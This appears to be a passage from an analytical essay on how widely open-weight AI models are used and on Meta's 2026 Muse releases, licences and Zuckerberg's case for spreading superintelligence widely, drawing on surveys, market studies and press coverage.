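OpenRouter's customers are also more willing than most people to use open models, according to Nagle, because the site is meant for switching between models. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data, objecting that it covers a limited range of models and users and leans towards models that developers cannot get through another service. Both biases probably make open models look more popular than they are.

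There is also an error in the other direction. When a hospital runs a downloaded model on its own servers, no marketplace records the tokens and nobody pays per token. This kind of use gives people the most control and is the hardest to count.

Spending records from ordinary businesses show a much smaller shift. Ramp, which handles companies' expenses, reports that 6.1% of its customers that spend on AI paid for a platform serving open and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominate what American businesses buy. The 6.1% would not include firms that run open models themselves or use them through a general cloud account.

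In *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, calls all the measurements of their adoption "incredibly imprecise". He relies mainly on how three start-ups that host open models are doing, and has not seen Amazon or Microsoft break down their cloud customers' usage by type of model. Volume on marketplaces has risen too much to be noise, but nobody can yet say what share of all AI use it represents.

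### How bond markets react

Bond prices reflect expectations about the whole economy, so they are broader than marketplace data but much harder to interpret. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds (the annual return investors get for holding them) fell around the release of new AI models, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren (2026) repeated the exercise in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* with 23 open-weight and 24 closed releases from late 2022 to 2025.

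Björkegren compared daily changes in bond yields with the general trend over a window from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. The regression allows for overlap between windows. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. With all the releases pooled, the two movements roughly cancelled out.

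The gap between open and closed releases, 27 to 30 basis points, is the most robust result. It largely held when Björkegren left out particular releases or compared the real dates with thousands of random draws. The rise around open releases is less certain, and in some tests it is hard to distinguish from the ordinary trend. Björkegren also tested whether the gap could be explained by how good the models were, how close they were to the best available, or whether a Chinese lab had made them, but none of these explained it consistently.

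One possible explanation would support the defenders. If anyone can adapt an open model, many kinds of firms may borrow to invest in AI, which would push interest rates up. But investors might also expect open models to bring faster growth or a greater risk of catastrophe, either of which would in theory raise yields. The release dates might also coincide with unrelated news. The study is a reason to think investors distinguish between open and closed models, but it does not show who they expect to gain. Share prices of American technology companies moved too erratically around the releases to settle that.

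### What keeps open models out of production

Developers try open models more often than they deploy them. Carey reports in *Mozilla Report* that SlashData, a research firm, surveyed 1,494 developers for Mozilla in May 2026. According to Mozilla, 79% used open models, but only 51% had one in production (in a product or service that people use), compared with 63% for closed models.

Mozilla asked what made open models difficult to use. These were the commonest answers, along with the one about quality:

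| Difficulty | Developers naming it |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model not good enough | 17% |

The critics can point to the top row, where computing is the most common obstacle even for people who only want to run a model, but it leads by only one point. Developers who had given up on open models complained no more about cost than those who had stayed, but they complained more about the daily work of keeping a model running. Larger companies were more likely to have closed models in production but hardly more likely to have open ones, so a bigger budget alone does not seem to solve the problem.

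Mozilla concludes that open models lack good tools and support. Mozilla promotes open software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the survey supports it better than the idea that the models themselves are too weak. If Mozilla is right, the companies that supply the missing tools could gain much of the control that open weights were supposed to spread.

### What local users want

Many members of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA have accepted that extra work. *Open AI in the Wild* examines 134 of the forum's posts and 2,270 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. The researchers used software to sort about 52,500 posts by topic, selected heavily discussed ones on relevant topics, and had one person code them for recurring themes.

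When forum users argued over the term "open source", those the researchers call purists often demanded everything needed to rebuild a model. Pragmatists thought that training code was of little use to anyone who could not afford to run it, and that most licence limits were too generous to affect an ordinary user.

Members wanted control for practical reasons. One complained that a closed service had broken their work by changing without notice, and another needed to keep therapy patients' information private. Costs depended on the task. One member processed 8 billion tokens for $20 of electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest online service. Another calculated that a new Apple computer would have to run nonstop at full capacity for six years before it paid for itself against OpenAI's prices.

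They could also pool resources. When the maker of a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM could not afford to train larger versions, other members lent their computers and produced three, the largest with 30 billion parameters. Defenders have this sort of participation in mind, and it needed no company's permission. But it was still fine-tuning, and some members doubted that volunteers with little funding could compete at building a good model from scratch.

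The study covers enthusiasts on one English-language forum and ends just after DeepSeek released R1, before most of the growth in Chinese models. It is good evidence that open weights give real control to people with the skill and patience to use it, but it cannot show how many such people there are. The survey suggests that even professional developers often find the work too demanding.

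## Meta's releases and licences as a test case

Zuckerberg's 2024 letter gave a business reason to expect Meta to keep releasing its models. Meta made its money elsewhere, so giving them away cost it little. Meta's conduct since then is a fair test of that reasoning. The company stopped releasing its best models and began selling access to them. It then resumed releasing some models, but not its strongest.

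### From Llama to Muse

Meta's commitment to openness always had an exception. Nolan (2025) quotes the letter's claim that open source is "necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. But Nolan also recalls a 2024 podcast in which Zuckerberg said that a big enough change in what AI could do might make a release unsafe. Zuckerberg repeated the exception in a July 2025 post about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field. He wrote that such systems would bring new dangers, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source".

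Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without releasing its weights. According to *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (Ars Technica, 2026), it was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division less than a year old, and a break from the Llama family, which had a middling reception among users and in independent rankings. Fortune (2026) reported that few people could use the model outside Meta's own products. Zuckerberg said at the launch that the Muse family would include new open models.

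Meta then began charging developers in July, when it introduced a paid tier with Muse Spark 1.1 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1*). Its prices were a fraction of similar models' prices. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can cover the difference with advertising revenue, which companies that depend on selling model access cannot do.

On 10 August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer, and promised those of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. It published them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. By then Meta had newer models. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it had not decided whether to release the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It had also launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced model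 that it wants to keep proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

The order of events does not fit well with the simple explanation that Meta closed its models because it had begun to sell access to them. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model three months before the paid tier existed, and both open releases came after the paid tier began. Meta may have planned to charge all along. It has clearly changed which models it lets the public download. In the Llama years Meta was more willing than most large technology companies to release its frontier models, but in 2026 it has released a large model only once it had a better one.

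The gap between Muse Spark Open and Muse Spark 1.3 is narrower than the version numbers suggest. Muse Spark Open came out about two months after the closed version of 1.2. In PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), Meta's engineers write that Muse Spark Open shares a base model with 1.3, so the two probably differ mainly in how Meta trained them afterwards.

### Meta's reasons for holding back Muse Wonder

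Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Bloomberg that Meta generally does not release its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Kitson, who reports the remark, does not explain what Wang meant by performance. The security reason is in line with what Zuckerberg wrote in 2025. The performance reason sounds more commercial, since rivals can copy and adapt a model once its weights are released. Nolan gives this as the usual business case against openness.

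Outsiders have little evidence for judging which reason mattered more. Meta tested Muse Spark Open against its own framework for the most severe risks and announced that it met the thresholds for release. Meta has published no performance data for Muse Wonder. The security reason would be much easier to believe if Meta published the same risk assessment for Muse Wonder and the model failed.

Zuckerberg also suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's decision on Muse Wonder, although he may have meant models that a company uses internally without announcing them.

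### Who needs Meta's permission

Meta has used three kinds of licence for its open-weight models. The Llama licence allowed commercial use by companies with up to 700 million monthly users (SoftwareSeni, *Llama Mistral DeepSeek and Qwen Licence Terms Compared for Commercial Use*). Muse Glimmer has the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which the software developer Willison (2026) called "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old" in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*. Meta wrote a new licence, the Muse Model License, for Muse Spark Open. Riley (2026) gives the fullest account of its terms in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*.

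| | Llama | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Most people and firms, but Meta withheld Llama 4's multimodal models from those based in the EU | Anyone | Developers may adapt it or build it into software without a fee, but not for military or critical infrastructure uses |
| When a firm needs Meta's permission | Above 700 million monthly users | Never | When it sells access to a copy that it hosts, if its gross revenue in a 12-month period has topped $20 million |
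| Who may host it for others | Any firm below the user limit | Anyone | Small hosts freely, larger ones by agreement with Meta |

The Llama limit affected very few companies. IntuitionLabs explains that in the Llama 4 version, Meta counted a company's users in the month before the model's release, so a start-up that grew past 700 million later would not have needed Meta's permission. Meta aimed the rule at firms that were already giants, namely its direct rivals.

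The new rule applies to much smaller companies, but only to hosts. By Riley's account, a bank with billions in revenue can build Muse Spark Open into its own software for free if it displays a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, while a hosting company with $25 million in revenue has to negotiate. In this respect the licence is more generous than Llama's to the largest users and stricter with companies that host the model for others.

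This weakens Zuckerberg's 2024 argument about lock-in, which relied on hosts competing to run the same model. Hosts do compete for now. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) names seven services that offered the model on the first day, among them Groq, Together AI and Nebius, a Dutch company that Kitson says receives substantial investment from Meta. But Meta sells its closed Muse models through its own service, so it competes with the established hosts that need its agreement. It could set terms that make their services more expensive than its own.

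Meta describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms" and does not call it open source. The restrictions on use would rule it out under the Open Source Initiative's definition. Glimmer's licence has no such restrictions, though a licence alone does not satisfy the definition. Mixpeek notes that access to Muse Spark Open on Hugging Face is gated, so users have to log in and accept conditions before downloading it.

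Kitson links the release to the EU's AI Act, which exempts genuinely open-source models from some documentation requirements. This exemption is a more plausible motive for Glimmer. It does not cover models that regulators classify as a systemic risk, and Constantin argues that frontier models fall into that category.

### What it takes to run Muse Spark Open

A company with the hardware can avoid the hosting rule by running the model itself. Meta's demonstration used two Apple Mac Studio desktops with M5 Ultra chips, linked to work as one machine. On this setup, the model fixed bugs and added features in an app for the social network Mastodon, and picked out and cropped the best shots from video footage.

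The main requirement is memory. Each Mac Studio can have up to 512 gigabytes. At 8 bits per parameter, 816 billion parameters take up 816 gigabytes, which fits on two machines but not one. At 16 bits, they would take up more than 1.6 terabytes, which is too much for two.

Speed is less of a problem than the model's size suggests, because it uses only 42 billion of its parameters for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, that means reading 42 gigabytes from memory. The chip reads 1.2 terabytes a second, so two machines that each held half the model and took turns could produce at most about 28 tokens a second. One person could work at that speed, but a business with thousands of customers would need a data centre or a host.

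Individuals and small teams with money for two high-end desktops gain the most independence. They can also change the model. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it would run without the safeguards built into Meta's own services, and provided tools for training the model further on the day it was released. For most businesses with many customers, the practical choice is to use a host, and Meta kept control over hosting.

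### The argument for a balance of power

Meta released Muse Glimmer on the same day Zuckerberg published his 6,500-word essay *The Future Is for Everyone*. In it, he calls for "balance of power as the foundation of safety" (quoted in Fox Business, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*).

Khaosod English's *What did Mark Zuckerberg said in his 6,500-word AI manifesto?* (2026) summarises his reasoning. He argues that people do not share one set of values, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent towards everyone, even under the many AI safety proposals that would control advanced systems tightly and make them follow human values. He concludes that safety has to come from many people having powerful AI, so that nobody can dominate the rest. For example, one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an enormous advantage in court, but not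 if everyone had one.

He also writes that most other labs build AI for companies, governments and other institutions, so institutions will gain power over individuals if those labs lead (quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). In Axios' *Zuckerberg*, an article published with the essay, he says centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss.

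This is hard to reconcile with his 2024 letter, where he counted on institutions' greater computing power to keep criminals in check. In the essay, he argues that individuals need protection from institutions, but if individuals' AI matched that of institutions, institutions would lose their advantage over criminals.

The courtroom example also assumes that the lawyers are equally good. Meta plans free or affordable access for everyone, with paid versions that allocate computing power by auction. Someone who can pay for more computing power would probably get a better lawyer, and Meta would still have Muse Wonder. A trial's fairness also depends partly on a judge whom neither side controls.

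In the essay, Zuckerberg mostly asked the US government to let companies build and release faster. He warned that a policy that delayed American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. He wanted the United States and its allies to add energy capacity and infrastructure more quickly. He also defended distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, when the Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models. According to Fortune (2026), he opposed restricting access to foreign open models and instead asked the government to remove hurdles for American ones.

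Most of these policies would benefit Meta. Distillation helps companies that are behind, including small developers, to catch up. But building data centres faster would mainly help the companies that own them, and the 2023 critique is chiefly concerned with those companies' power. The request about foreign models is the exception, because Chinese models compete directly with Muse Spark Open and Meta would have gained from restrictions on them.

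### Replies to the essay

404 Media called the essay "deranged" and argued that Zuckerberg posts such pieces to serve Meta, in this case to answer a backlash against AI and the company's practices. 404 Media may well be right about the motive, but that does not settle whether spreading AI widely would make people safer.

Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* makes a more useful objection, that "access is not power". It accepts that concentrated AI is a real danger, but argues that a personal agent supplied by one of the world's largest platforms does not give its user control over AI. The essay treats the two as the same. Meta cannot change, withdraw or watch a downloaded copy of Muse Glimmer, but it still decides what its own agent will do and what it costs, even though the agent may let people do far more than before.

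Zuckerberg wants personal agents to have a private mode in which even Meta cannot see users' information, but Axios reports that Meta's current policies let it train on nearly everything people do with its assistant, apart from a recently added incognito mode. Zuckerberg also says that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. People who run a local copy of a model do not have to rely on his promises about privacy or the board.

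In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly rejects the choice the essay presents between superintelligence held by an elite and superintelligence that Meta distributes to everyone. Governments could also require independent audits, make companies liable for harm, enforce existing privacy law or fund public research. Several of these measures would limit a company's power whether or not it releases weights, so they apply to Muse Wonder as much as to Glimmer.

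Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, questions the idea of a balance. It compares superintelligence to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*, where a ruling family splits and both sides keep their dragons. The comparison illustrates how rivals with devastating weapons may fight instead of restraining one another. It applies better to a few governments or companies with superintelligence than to people running a 30-billion-parameter model at home.

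### How far Meta's case generalises

Meta's record refutes the claim that a company that profits from open models will reliably keep releasing its best ones. It does not show that open-weight developers in general will act as Meta has, because some have released their largest models on freer terms. According to IntuitionLabs, Mistral 3, the largest Qwen3 models and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 all came with unmodified Apache or MIT licences. Moonshot changed the MIT licence for Kimi K2 only to require that very large commercial products credit the model (Willison, 2026).

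However, Alibaba also gave a smaller model freer terms than its large one, Qwen 3.8-Max. It had earlier required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to get permission to use Qwen2.5-72B, then released Qwen3 without such a limit. Alibaba has thus both loosened and tightened its terms, and Meta could loosen its own again.

Competing models also limit how much Meta gains from its licence. In Meta's own benchmark results, reported by Riley, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 85 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 76.4 for Muse Spark Open. Muse Spark Open beat every listed rival at choosing and using software tools. Customers who dislike the hosting rule can therefore switch to a Chinese model without losing much, but those who want an American one have less choice. On JobBench, a test of AI agents, the open models from Thinking Machines Lab and Nvidia scored 31.1 and 27.2,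 against 61.8 for Muse Spark Open. The results warrant some caution because, according to Fortune, Meta admitted using specially tuned, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its published scores.

The case also cannot show why Meta changed course. Within about a year, Meta set up a new lab, caught up with much of the competition and began to charge developers, and any of these could have made it more protective of its best model. Wang has given a new reason for continuing to release other models: he expects open models to dominate the industry and wants the centre of their development to stay in the United States. That reason would still apply if selling access became a large business for Meta, but releasing a model one step behind Muse Wonder would be enough to serve that aim.
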